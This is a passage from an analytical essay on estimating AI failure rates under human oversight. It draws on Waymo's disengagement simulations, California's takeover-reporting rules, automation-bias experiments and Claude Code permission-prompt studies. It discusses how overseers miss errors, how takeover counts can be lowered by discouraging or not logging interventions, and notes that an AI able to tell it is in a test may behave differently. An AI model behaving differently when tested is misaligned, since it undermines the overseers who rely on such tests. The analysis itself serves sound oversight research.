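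Next they check whether the simulated car would ever have overlapped with another road user, assuming everyone else moved exactly as they did in reality. An overlap shows only a possible collision, because the others were reacting to what the operator did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and drives on at the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind hits it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

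If the simulated car's path overlaps another road user's recorded path, a model of human behavior replaces the recording. The model simulates braking or swerving after a realistic delay, within the physical limits of braking and steering. Waymo calibrated its models on real collisions and near-collisions, and it uses different ones for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. If the simulated car still hits something, the engineers grade the severity based on the object, the speed and the angle of impact.

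The grades come from an international standard for vehicle safety. S0 means no injury is expected, and S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor or worse injury. Schwall and colleagues divide S1 by whether an air bag in any of the vehicles went off or would have gone off. No contact reached the two higher grades.

| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 |
| S1, no air bag | 1 | 8 |
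| S1, air bag in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Over 6.1 million miles, there were 3.0 actual contacts per million miles, or 7.7 including simulated contacts. These figures approximate the treatment-policy and hypothetical rates, respectively, but both need a correction.

Twenty contacts physically happened, but only 18 are listed as actual. In the other two, the operator disengaged before the impact, and the simulation showed a somewhat worse impact without the disengagement, so Schwall and colleagues counted both as simulated. That is right for a hypothetical rate, but a treatment-policy rate has to count them as contacts that occurred. One of the 20 contacts happened to a car with nobody in the driver's seat. It came from a separate set of 65,000 driverless miles, driven between January 2019 and September 2020, and doesn't belong in a rate for cars with operators. That leaves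 19 actual contacts with an operator aboard, or 3.1 per million miles, and 46 with the simulated ones included, or 7.5 per million.

Even the 46 may be slightly too high, because it counts both the contacts that operators prevented and all those that happened, including any that an operator caused by taking over. In the running example, the same sum would be 56 + 15 = 71, one more than the correct total of 70.

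The simulated contacts were also more serious and of a different kind. Thirteen of the 29 reached S1, compared with 4 of the 18 actual contacts. In 14 of the 18 actual contacts, another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo car, which an operator can do little to prevent. Fourteen of the 29 simulated contacts were angled collisions, which happen when vehicles cross or turn at a junction, compared with only 1 of the 18 actual contacts. An engineer who saw only the actual contacts would have concluded that the main danger was being hit from behind.

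### How far to trust the simulations

Waymo's simulations cover only the few seconds after a disengagement. That is long enough to show whether the car would have hit a truck in front of it, but not whether a wrong turn would have led to a problem two streets later. Each simulation also removes only one takeover, so it starts from a situation that the operator's earlier takeovers helped create. Without those takeovers, the car might never have reached that situation, or might have reached it in a worse state. The total therefore doesn't show what a fleet would have done over a whole year without operators.

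The paper's results assume one fixed response for each road user, but real drivers' responses vary, partly because some are looking at their phones. In the only simulated head-on collision, a vehicle was driving the wrong way late at night. The simulated Waymo car braked to a stop, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. The analysts had assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. If that driver had swerved in time, the count of simulated air-bag crashes would have been four instead of five.

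Errors from missed collisions could be larger. The models of human reactions are applied only after the first check finds an overlap, so they can remove a possible collision but can't add one that the check missed. Schwall and colleagues accept that some events without a simulated contact might have ended in a collision, for instance if another driver had been distracted. They found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. If each of those had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of contact, they would have added about as many contacts as the simulations found, or more. The true average chance is probably much lower, since only a tiny fraction of disengagements had anything to do with safety. But a yes-or-no answer for each event hides this uncertainty. Schwall and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities instead, though they note that this would be more complex.

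The severity estimates have a similar gap, because the simulations stop at the first impact, and a car pushed into the next lane might be hit again. Police-reported data for the kind of roads where Waymo drove suggest that this seldom matters. No later impact was worse than the first in 99% of collisions between vehicles and in 95% of fatal collisions.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because the driving software and the models of human reactions both belong to Waymo. The company had an interest in reporting a low number, but it published 29 contacts that occurred only in simulation and that no regulator's crash list would have included, and it described the eight most serious events one by one. The figure of 7.5 per million miles is best read as an informed estimate for the 2019 software on those roads, and it is more informative about driverless operation than the figure of 3.1.

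The gap between the two rates also depends on who was in the driver's seat. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, and monitored them for drowsiness. A car owner who was only half paying attention would probably prevent fewer contacts, which would make the gap smaller.

### After Waymo removed the driver

Waymo later ran its cars without a human driver, which had previously been done only in simulation. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles this way, according to Waymo's public safety data. About 92 million of those miles were in Phoenix, and the rest were in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. There were 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an air bag went off in any vehicle, compared with Waymo's estimate of 1.61 for human drivers in the same areas.

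The air-bag crashes allow a rough comparison with 2019, since both sources count air bags in any of the vehicles involved.

| | Air-bag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| 2019, operator aboard, crashes that happened | 0.33 (2 crashes) |
| 2019, operator aboard, simulated crashes included | 1.15 (7 crashes) |
| Phoenix, no driver, to June 2026 | 0.30 (about 28 crashes) |

The driverless cars in Phoenix crashed about as often per mile as the 2019 cars did with their operators, and just over a quarter as often as the simulations imply the 2019 cars would have alone. Chance is unlikely to explain the second difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the seven crashes is 0.46 to 2.4 per million miles, entirely above the Phoenix rate. But this doesn't show that the simulations were too pessimistic.

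The main reason is that the software changed. The simulations used the 2019 versions, while the driverless record pools many later releases of software and hardware, and most of its miles come from recent years. Waymo also tests each new configuration against its own safety criteria before release, so a low driverless crash rate is partly the result of waiting until the cars were good enough.

The roads and the human help differ as well. The 2019 cars drove in the suburbs east of Phoenix, on roads with limits up to 45 mph. The later record covers five metropolitan areas and leaves out freeways, and even its Phoenix figure may not cover the same streets. In some difficult situations, a driverless car can also contact a person at Waymo, who gives it more information about its surroundings. In estimand terms, the record is hypothetical for the operator behind the wheel, since there was none,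 and treatment-policy for remote assistance, since Waymo counts crashes whether or not anyone helped. This is useful to a passenger or a city council because it describes the service on offer, but it doesn't give the crash rate for a car that nobody helps.

A direct test would use a single version of the software. Waymo would simulate the disengagements from that version's supervised miles, then run it on the same roads with no driver and compare the two rates. The 65,000 early driverless miles come closest to such a test, but they are far too few. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, about half a contact would be expected in that distance, and one occurred. That result is consistent with the simulations, but almost as consistent with a rate several times higher or lower. Schwall and colleagues say they ended the driverless period in September 2020 to include that collision, which pushes the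 rate up. To show with 95% confidence that the air-bag rate was below the simulated 1.15 per million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 2.6 million miles without any such crash. A developer that updates its software often may replace the tested version before then.

Outsiders can recalculate Waymo's driverless crash rates because the company publishes its mileage and takes its crash counts from reports it must file with NHTSA, but they still have to trust the mileage figures. In July 2026, Quartz reported that critics wanted more independent evaluations because much of the data comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners.

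### Whether anyone can estimate the rate

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and four colleagues reject some hypothetical estimands. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (October 2026), they give withholding rescue medication as an example of an intervention that "can never occur in the real world". They argue that researchers therefore can't validly estimate its effect under reasonable assumptions. They also see no use for such an estimate, since in practice nobody deprives a patient of an available rescue medication.

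Hernán and colleagues object to only some "what if" questions. They accept asking what would happen if all patients followed a realistic treatment plan, including its rules for changing the dose, stopping or switching drugs. A patient who stops because of a serious side effect, as the plan allows, is still following it, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor is not. People can carry out such a plan, so researchers can hope to learn its effects from people who did.

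Estimation is difficult because it depends on a condition that statisticians call positivity. Drury and colleagues explain that every patient must have had a non-zero chance of receiving each of the treatments being compared. If every patient in a diabetes trial whose blood sugar passes a limit gets rescue medication, the trial contains nobody above the limit who went without it. An analyst can extrapolate from patients with milder disease, but the answer then depends on the statistical model because there are no such patients to observe. A conscientious overseer creates the same problem. If the clerk stops every large payment to a new bank account, the log has no example of the AI completing one.

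The defenders of hypothetical strategies mostly answer the charge of irrelevance. Qu and Lipkovich (2021), in *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*, argue that researchers should use hypothetical strategies for most intercurrent events. Both work for the drug company Eli Lilly. They wrote during the COVID-19 pandemic, when lockdowns kept patients from clinics and interrupted their treatment, and few doctors wanted to know how a drug performs under those conditions. They distinguish three scenarios:

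- The patient stays on the assigned treatment and the event does not occur. They call this the controlled direct strategy.
- The patient counts as untreated from the beginning.
- The patient takes the treatment until the event, and then has no treatment at all.

The first corresponds to an AI that carries on by itself. Qu and Lipkovich suggest it for rescue medication given for ethical reasons, arguing that rescue in a trial may not resemble ordinary care. The third corresponds to a self-driving car that stops at the point of takeover and stays there because nobody comes to drive it. Its failure rate could be quite different, since a stationary car may be harmless in a parking lot but dangerous on a fast road.

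Qu and Lipkovich argue that the treatment-policy strategy can also be irrelevant. Patients in a trial change treatment for individual reasons, so the result depends on a mix of decisions that another clinic won't reproduce. The criticism is fair, and it also applies when overseers have different habits, but it doesn't solve the problem of estimation. They say their first scenario fits best when patients stop treatment for reasons unrelated to the drug, such as a lockdown, whereas rescue medication and takeovers usually come when the treatment or the AI is doing badly.

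Akacha and Bretz (2022), in *The hypothetical strategy*, warn against letting the difficulty of estimating an effect decide whether it is worth knowing. In a fictional exchange, based on a real study, a drug company proposes a scenario without additional medication and the regulator rejects it. The company and the regulator argue about untestable assumptions and never discuss whether the scenario matters to patients. Akacha and Bretz, who work for the drug company Novartis, would first decide whether the scenario is relevant. They regard scenarios that can't occur in future practice as probably irrelevant. For example, doctors prescribe immunosuppressants for a rare kidney disease that has no approved treatment. A trial may have to allow these drugs as rescue medication, but doctors would rather avoid them once a better treatment arrives, so the effect without them is worth knowing. Morris,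 Ocampo and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective on "Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies"*, similarly propose a "tangibility criterion" for judging whether a strategy is useful in practice.

By that standard, removing an AI's overseer is often a good scenario. Waymo has done it, and other companies have to decide whether they should. Hernán and colleagues' complaint about irrelevance is stronger where the overseer will remain. If the law requires a doctor to sign every prescription that an AI drafts, hospitals can't choose to do without the doctor. It is then more useful to ask how many wrong prescriptions get through under a stated rule for checking them. Even so, a hospital may want to know how bad the drafts are, since tired doctors may miss errors.

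Estimating what would have happened without intervention is easier for AI than for medicine in one respect. The firm can run the payments program unchecked in a test account, on copies of last month's invoices, whereas a medical trial can't ethically leave a patient to deteriorate for the sake of the data. In the test account, the program completes the large payments to new bank accounts that the clerk would have stopped, which supplies the outcomes missing from the log. If the whole task takes place on a computer, the firm may even be able to restore the system to its state just before an overseer took over and let the AI continue from there.

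This answers Hernán and colleagues only as far as the test resembles the real work. In a test account, no supplier will call to complain about a missing payment, and an AI that can tell it is in a test may behave differently. The firm also has to be sure that nothing the program does can affect anything outside the test account.

For a car in traffic, the advantage is much smaller. A closed track is safe, but it has none of the inattentive drivers who caused most of the trouble in Waymo's simulations, and on a public road the operator can't ethically wait for a collision. Where operators always step in, the estimate has to come from a model of what the other drivers would have done, which is the kind of assumption that Hernán and colleagues distrust. The alternative is to remove the operator, starting with a few easy roads, and count the crashes. This measures the rate without an operator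 directly, but it puts the public at risk while the data is collected.

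## Counting every takeover as a failure

An analyst can calculate the composite rate, 3.10% in the running example, just by counting, without a simulation, a test account or a theory about what other drivers would have done.

One reason to count every takeover as a failure is that the overseer, who could see the road or the invoice, decided that the AI should not carry on. An analyst who later calls that takeover unnecessary may well know less than the overseer did. Even a takeover that prevented nothing takes up the clerk's time, and the firm bought the program to prepare payments by itself. Similarly, if a carmaker tells customers that they can read while the car drives, having to grab the wheel is a failure of the product even if there was never going to be a crash.

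The hypothetical rate also can't be higher than the composite rate, because every task that the AI would have failed alone ends in either a takeover or harm. Suppose a hospital would accept an AI that gets 1% of its draft prescriptions wrong, and doctors change or reject only 0.8% of the drafts, with no errors among the rest. The hospital then knows that the AI is good enough without simulating anything, as long as the AI doesn't rely on the doctors in some other way, such as by asking them questions.

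Takeovers are also more common than harm, so changes in the composite rate are easier to detect. If a new version of the payments program doubled that rate from 3.1% to 6.2%, a developer would need roughly 700 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a doubling in harm, from 14 to 28 tasks per 10,000, would take about 17,000 per version.

### Rescue medication as treatment failure

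Drug trials offer a precedent. The ICH guideline's reason for the composite strategy is that some events are themselves informative about how the patient fared. Its example is a patient who stops taking a drug because of toxic side effects. If the trial records each patient as a success or a failure, that patient counts as a failure. Eczema trials often treat rescue medication the same way, counting a patient who needed it as a non-responder even if their skin is clear at the final visit.

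The semaglutide trial *PIONEER 1* shows the appeal of counting rescue as failure. Under the treatment-policy strategy, rescue medication made the drug look less effective, because far more patients needed it on placebo. Counting each rescue as a failure would have made the drug look better. That seems fair, since one benefit of the tablet is that it spares patients a second drug.

But the trial had safeguards that AI overseers usually lack. The researchers set the blood-sugar limit at which patients qualified for rescue in advance. The trial was also double-blind, so a doctor's nervousness would have affected both groups equally. A safety driver has no preset threshold for taking over and knows that the car is driving itself. A developer can copy part of the design by giving overseers a written rule for stepping in and not telling them which version is running. That makes a comparison between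 two versions fairer, but both rates still depend on the rule.

Counting every takeover as a failure also gives them all the same weight. The nasal polyps trial gave the worst possible score to patients who needed surgery, which is defensible because surgery is unpleasant. But with a yes-or-no outcome, a clerk's correction of a misspelled reference adds as much to the composite rate as a $1 million payment to the wrong account.

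### How many takeovers Waymo had

Waymo's 2019 data show how much larger a count of all takeovers can be than a count of dangerous ones. Schwall and colleagues give no total for disengagements in their paper's main results, but two of their figures imply a minimum. Waymo did not publish this minimum, which is calculated below.

- More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, so fewer than 0.1% led to one.
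- There were 29 simulated contacts.
- If 29 is less than 0.1% of the total, the total is more than 29 ÷ 0.001 = 29,000.
- The cars drove 6.1 million miles with an operator, and 29,000 ÷ 6.1 is about 4,750. That makes more than 4,700 disengagements per million miles, or at least one every 210 miles.

This assumes that the 99.9% applies to the same disengagements that produced the 29 contacts. The true total could be much higher, because "more than 99.9%" sets no upper limit on it.

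The estimate for the same cars without takeovers was 7.5 contacts per million miles, so the composite rate is more than 600 times as high. Waymo counted any switch out of automated driving as a disengagement, and many may have been routine, such as an operator pulling in for a break. A composite rate for these cars would mostly measure how often operators had some reason to drive.

With so many harmless takeovers in the count, a real change in safety would be very hard to see. Doubling the number of simulated contacts would have added 29 to a total of about 29,000, an increase of about 0.1%. A total that size typically varies by about 170 from chance alone.

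The payments program has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a new version makes twice as many errors and the clerk is as alert as before. Without takeovers, the AI would now fail in 140 tasks. The clerk steps in for 120 of them and misses 20. The 240 unnecessary takeovers weren't caused by real errors, so their number probably stays about the same. The composite rate then rises only from 3.10% to 3.80%, although the program makes twice as many errors. To detect that change, the developer needs roughly 11,000 tasks per version. That is still fewer than it would need if it measured harm, but the saving is far smaller than the figure of 700 tasks implied.

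### What a manager can do to the number

A rescue and a missed failure each add one task to the composite count, so catching an error doesn't lower the composite rate. Every unnecessary takeover also adds one, which makes the AI look worse. A cautious overseer therefore raises the rate, as in the earlier example of the anxious clerk, where it rose above 10% while harm almost disappeared.

A firm can also lower the measured failure rate by discouraging takeovers. Suppose the manager tells the clerk to step in only when sure that something is wrong. Takeovers fall from 300 to 120, and most of the takeovers avoided were unnecessary. But the clerk now steps in for only 45 of the 70 tasks that the AI would fail, preventing harm in 42 of those 45, and lets the remaining 25 failures go through. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

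| | Clerk steps in freely | Clerk steps in only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 300 | 120 |
| Takeovers in tasks the AI would have failed | 60 | 45 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 25 |
| Tasks that end in harm | 15 | 28 |
| Treatment-policy rate | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| Hypothetical rate | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| Composite rate | 3.10% | 1.45% |

The composite rate has more than halved, but harm has nearly doubled. An honest manager could cause this, because telling staff not to interrupt the program without good reason sounds like ordinary efficiency. Dismissing the clerk would lower the composite rate further. By the earlier figures, the AI would fail in 90 tasks if nobody were there to answer its questions. The composite rate would be 0.90%, and all 90 failures would do harm.

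The same pressure is more worrying in a car, where a safety driver may have a second or two to decide. A driver who knows the company dislikes takeovers might wait to see whether the car corrects its own mistake. A composite rate is therefore safer as a way for engineers to find problems than as a target for the overseers' supervisors.

### California's disengagement reports

California is the best example of a regulator relying on takeover reports. For years, companies testing self-driving cars on its roads had to report their disengagements annually to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Twenty companies had to file reports for 2017, according to the trade magazine Automotive Testing Technology International. In 2018 the campaign group Consumer Watchdog called these reports, along with crash reports, "a window" for the public into how far the technology had come. It also cited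 the disengagement reports as evidence that the cars still needed a human driver.

The DMV's 2024 draft rules would have increased disengagement reporting to monthly, a change that San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2024), welcomed. But manufacturers objected that disengagements often happen for routine or discretionary reasons and are less related to safety than other measures. In December 2025 the DMV dropped the reports from its proposal, and in April 2026 it adopted rules without them. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

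Accounts differ on whether California's old rule counted the same disengagements that Waymo counted in Phoenix. The DMV describes the rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". In 2020, Schwall and colleagues wrote that their own definition was broader than California's, which they said covered only certain safety-relevant disengagements.

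The old text supports Waymo's description. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a deactivation in a car with a test driver only when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the driver to take immediate manual control. An operator who switched to manual driving to park for lunch did not have to report it. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators, also gives this narrower definition.

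The DMV may have been describing what companies sent in rather than what the rule required. Companies can disagree about when safe operation "requires" a takeover, so a cautious one might report every doubtful case while a competitor reports very few. That is a good reason not to rank companies by their disengagements, but a regulator could also respond by defining safety-related takeovers more clearly.

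### The rule that replaced them

Under the new rule, whether a takeover must be reported depends on its cause. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company testing with a driver to report each time the driver takes over in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers, but not choosing the destination.

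The definition of the failure requires a "malfunction in an automated driving system and/or other vehicle system" that leaves the automation incapable of "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". Such failures include cases where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers that count, with a test driver | After a detected failure of the technology, or when safety required immediate manual control | In response to a malfunction that prevents reliable driving |
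| Cars with no driver | Deactivations that safety required | Stops in a travel lane after which a person must drive or retrieve the car |
| Frequency during testing | Annual | Monthly |
| Location | Type of road | Coordinates |

Parts of this are an improvement. Monthly reports with exact coordinates are more useful than an annual summary, and the DMV can ask for sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure. Companies must also report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so Waymo could not leave out a takeover on the grounds that its software predicted no collision.

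That last provision means California still uses a composite measure, since a takeover that meets the definition counts regardless of what would have happened without it. But the DMV has dropped the old rule's second situation, in which safety required a takeover whether or not anything had broken.

### What the new filter may leave out

Suppose a self-driving car waiting to turn left misjudges the speed of an oncoming truck and pulls out. Its sensors are working, the software is running as written, and no warning appears. The test driver brakes hard. Under the old rule, the company had to report this because safety required the takeover. Under the new rule, the company has to report it only if the car's bad decision counts as a malfunction.

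A company could reasonably count it as a failure when a car pulls out in front of trucks, since the car isn't driving reliably. The DMV's list of causes for these reports includes the actions of other road users, which suggests that the DMV doesn't mean only broken parts. Another company could just as easily decide that the system did what its engineers designed it to do. Elsewhere in the same rules, the DMV requires companies to address both "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function". Engineers use the first term for hazards caused by faults, and the second for hazards that arise when nothing is faulty but the design isn't good enough for the situation. The reporting rule clearly covers the first kind of hazard, but it's doubtful that it covers the second.

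In six of Waymo's 29 simulated contacts, the Waymo car was changing lanes or turning and collided with a vehicle going straight. Nearly all of the paper's actual and simulated events involved a mistake or traffic violation by another road user. On a strict reading of the new rule, a takeover that prevented one of these contacts would go unreported unless something had also malfunctioned, so the rule might exclude many of the most useful takeovers.

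SFMTA (2025) raised this difficulty before the DMV adopted the rule. It called the new term "deeply problematic" and said that it appeared to be "entirely subjective", perhaps more so than "disengagement". SFMTA did not necessarily oppose replacing the older term, but it wanted to see the reporting template to judge whether that would remove the subjectivity. A template can standardize how a company describes a malfunction, but it is less likely to settle whether one occurred.

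At a hearing in June 2025, Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance urged the DMV to keep strong reporting on disengagements and braking. Taxi drivers have an interest in the matter because they compete with robotaxis, but Gruberg also described Waymo cars making illegal turns and failing to yield. The DMV replied that its new reports reflect safety-critical incidents more accurately.

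Waymo asked the DMV for an even narrower definition that would count only failures "likely to result in immediate trip cessation without intervention". The DMV refused because that would exclude safety-relevant problems that need a human response but don't end the trip at once. This was the right decision, and the same reasoning applies to the car that pulls out in front of a truck. That car also needs a human response, and its trip might otherwise continue.

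The new rules partly fill the gap with reports of hard braking by the car itself during testing, which may reveal some bad decisions. But these reports cover only roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, and SFMTA pointed out that San Francisco has almost no such roads apart from freeways. SFMTA also warned that a company might not report a driverless car that blocks a street for half an hour while waiting for remote help, since the car might still be able to continue.

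The choice of definition affects a lot of driving. According to the Assembly's paper, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, over half of them with a test driver. The choice also affects the companies' business, because a company applying to test without a driver must give the DMV its number of reportable system failures over the previous year, along with its mileage. The company first decides whether a takeover was a response to a malfunction, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it wasn't.

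### Takeovers that leave no record

Leaving a takeover out of a report has the same effect on the composite rate as never recording it. In the running example, suppose that 100 of the 300 takeovers are not recorded, perhaps because the clerk corrected those payments on the bank's website instead of in the program, and that none of the 100 ended in harm. The log then contains 200 takeovers and 10 failures without a takeover, a total of 210 tasks. The composite rate falls from 3.10% to 2.10%.

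The AI and the clerk have not changed, and the same 15 payments went wrong. Yet a manager who compared the two figures would conclude that the program had improved by about a third. The condition about harm matters because tasks that end in harm stay in the composite count even if nobody recorded the takeover.

This gap could easily mislead a buyer comparing two products. One vendor's software might log every edit a clerk makes, while another's logs a takeover only when the clerk presses a "reject" button. The second product would look better even if both made the same mistakes. The same gap can mislead a developer who releases a new model and a redesigned review screen in the same week.

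The lower rate also doesn't show which takeovers are missing. If the missing 100 include all 56 rescues, the log contains no cases where the clerk prevented harm. The composite rate would still be 2.10%, the same as if all 100 were unnecessary takeovers.

If enough records are missing, the composite rate stops being a ceiling. With 250 harmless takeovers unrecorded, the log shows only 60 tasks with a takeover or harm, or 0.60%. That is below the 0.70% of tasks that the AI would fail without takeovers. A buyer who relies on the ceiling has to know that the log is complete. For payments this is fairly easy to check, because the firm can compare what the program prepared with what the bank sent. Any difference means somebody changed the payment, whether or not they pressed the button.

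## Whether overseers catch failures at a steady rate

If 0.15% of payments went wrong last month with the clerk checking them, a manager may expect about the same next month. The manager is then assuming that the program will make errors as often as before and that the clerk will catch the same share of them.

Harm can arise in two ways. Either the AI would have failed alone and nobody prevented it, or the AI would have finished safely and a takeover caused the harm. Adding the two gives a formula:

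harm rate = would-be failure rate × (1 − share rescued) + harm caused by takeovers

The would-be failure rate is the hypothetical rate. The share rescued is the proportion of would-be failures that a takeover prevented. In the running example, this is 56 out of 70, or 80%. The table applies the formula to this example and to two possible changes.

| | Would-be failure rate | Share rescued | Harm caused by takeovers | Harm rate |
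|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.70% | 80% | 0.01% | 0.15% |
| Same AI, clerk catches less | 0.70% | 60% | 0.01% | 0.29% |
| Better AI, clerk catches much less | 0.35% | 50% | 0.01% | about 0.19% |

If the share rescued falls to 60%, perhaps because the clerk has twice as many payments to read, harm nearly doubles although the program hasn't changed. In the bottom row, the program makes half as many errors, but the clerk has come to trust it and rescues only half of them, so harm rises by nearly a quarter. A manager who looked only at harm would conclude that the update had made the program worse. In this example, halving the errors reduces harm only if the clerk still rescues more than 60% of the remaining errors.

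Harm depends on the share of failures the overseer misses, so a small drop in the share caught matters most when the overseer is very good. If an overseer goes from catching 95% of failures to 90%, twice as many get through, while a drop from 50% to 45% lets through only a tenth more.

To prevent a failure, an overseer has to notice the problem in time to act and then take over successfully. Most experiments measure only whether people notice.

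### Experiments with wrong advice and planted errors

Researchers who plant errors know how many there were to find, which an ordinary log doesn't show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

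| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column approximates the share of AI errors that radiologists rescued, because it covers cases where the advice was wrong and the radiologist still reached the right answer. Even the most experienced group missed 54.5% of the errors, and the inexperienced group missed 80.2%. A clinic that replaced its very experienced readers with inexperienced ones would therefore let through nearly 50% more errors with the same AI.

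These figures don't apply directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, and it was wrong in 30% of the later cases, which is probably more than a clinic would tolerate for long.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomised trial, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, that tested whether wrong advice reduces the accuracy of doctors trained to use AI. Automation bias is undue trust in automated output. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor worked through six cases and could consult, change or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors got error-free suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the error-free group and 73.3% in the other group.

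Those averages cover all six cases. If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those three was about 23 percentage points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the loss of correct ones, and the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy on a simulated diagnosis task significantly below baseline. A hospital that tests its doctors without the AI may therefore overestimate how many of the AI's errors they will catch. The review also finds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. By that logic, a clerk with the original invoice on the screen should catch more errors than one who has to phone the supplier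 to check.

Checking can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A payments clerk would have the same trouble with an invoice the program never processed, since there would be no payment to check.

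The largest experiment involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

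Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these prompts. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they risked none of their own code and may have been less careful than usual, though people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. The study measures how people respond to one kind of yes-or-no prompt. A programmer who reads the finished code might still catch an error missed at the prompt.

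### Whether people catch less as errors become rarer

The example of a better AI with a worse record depends on people becoming less vigilant as the AI improves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that an agent that usually works correctly can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users get complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and doesn't include detection rates.

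The closest thing to a measurement comes from Anthropic's testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Testers who had seen 50 harmless prompts in a row may well have stopped expecting a harmful one, but they may also have been tired or in a hurry to finish. The study can't separate these explanations because every session had exactly one dangerous command. To do that, researchers would have to randomly assign testers to sessions with the same number of prompts, some with one dangerous command and others with ten.

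The testers already missed most failures, so the fall in the share they catch from 17% to 5% would raise harm by only about 14%, as the share missed goes from 83% to 95%. If the payments clerk's share fell by the same 12 points, from 80% to 68%, the share missed would go from 20% to 32%, and 60% more failures would get through.

Comparing the experiments gives weak evidence that overseers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Reviewers removed most errors from speech-recognition notes, where errors were very common. Radiologists corrected between a fifth and just under half of the wrong suggestions when 30% of all suggestions were wrong, and programmers refused about one dangerous command in seven when each session had only one such command. The evidence is weak because correcting a transcript, grading a mammogram and approving a command are very different jobs.

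Individual accidents fit the idea too. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Tesla driver who had used the Autopilot driver-assistance system regularly for months and posted videos praising it. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes when the car drove under a truck, killing the driver, whose hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds despite seven visual and six audible warnings. One fatal crash doesn't show how other drivers behave after months without trouble, and drivers who stayed alert are much less likely to appear in a collection of accidents.

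A developer should still expect overseers to catch a smaller share of failures as an AI improves, because several kinds of evidence suggest this and none of these studies found people becoming more watchful. Nobody has measured how much the share falls for a given improvement. A firm that installs a better version of its payments program therefore can't assume that the clerk will keep catching 80% of its failures.

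### How people supervise coding agents

Records of real use show how people's habits differ, but not how many failures people catch. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions up to early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

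Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of its turns (a turn is the work it does between starting and stopping), and more experienced users in around 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the change could raise or lower the share of failures rescued. A user who watches the whole task may notice a bad strategy that no single prompt would have revealed, but a user who has switched off approvals may see a destructive command only after it has run. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if nobody had become better at spotting errors. And people who found the agent unhelpful may have given up long before their 750th session.

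The reasons for interrupting don't show whether overseers catch failures at a steady rate either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to carry on alone. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions. Even a genuine correction might have been unnecessary, since the agent might have found the mistake on its next step. Counting every interruption as a failure would make the same agent appear to fail nearly twice as often for experienced users as for beginners.

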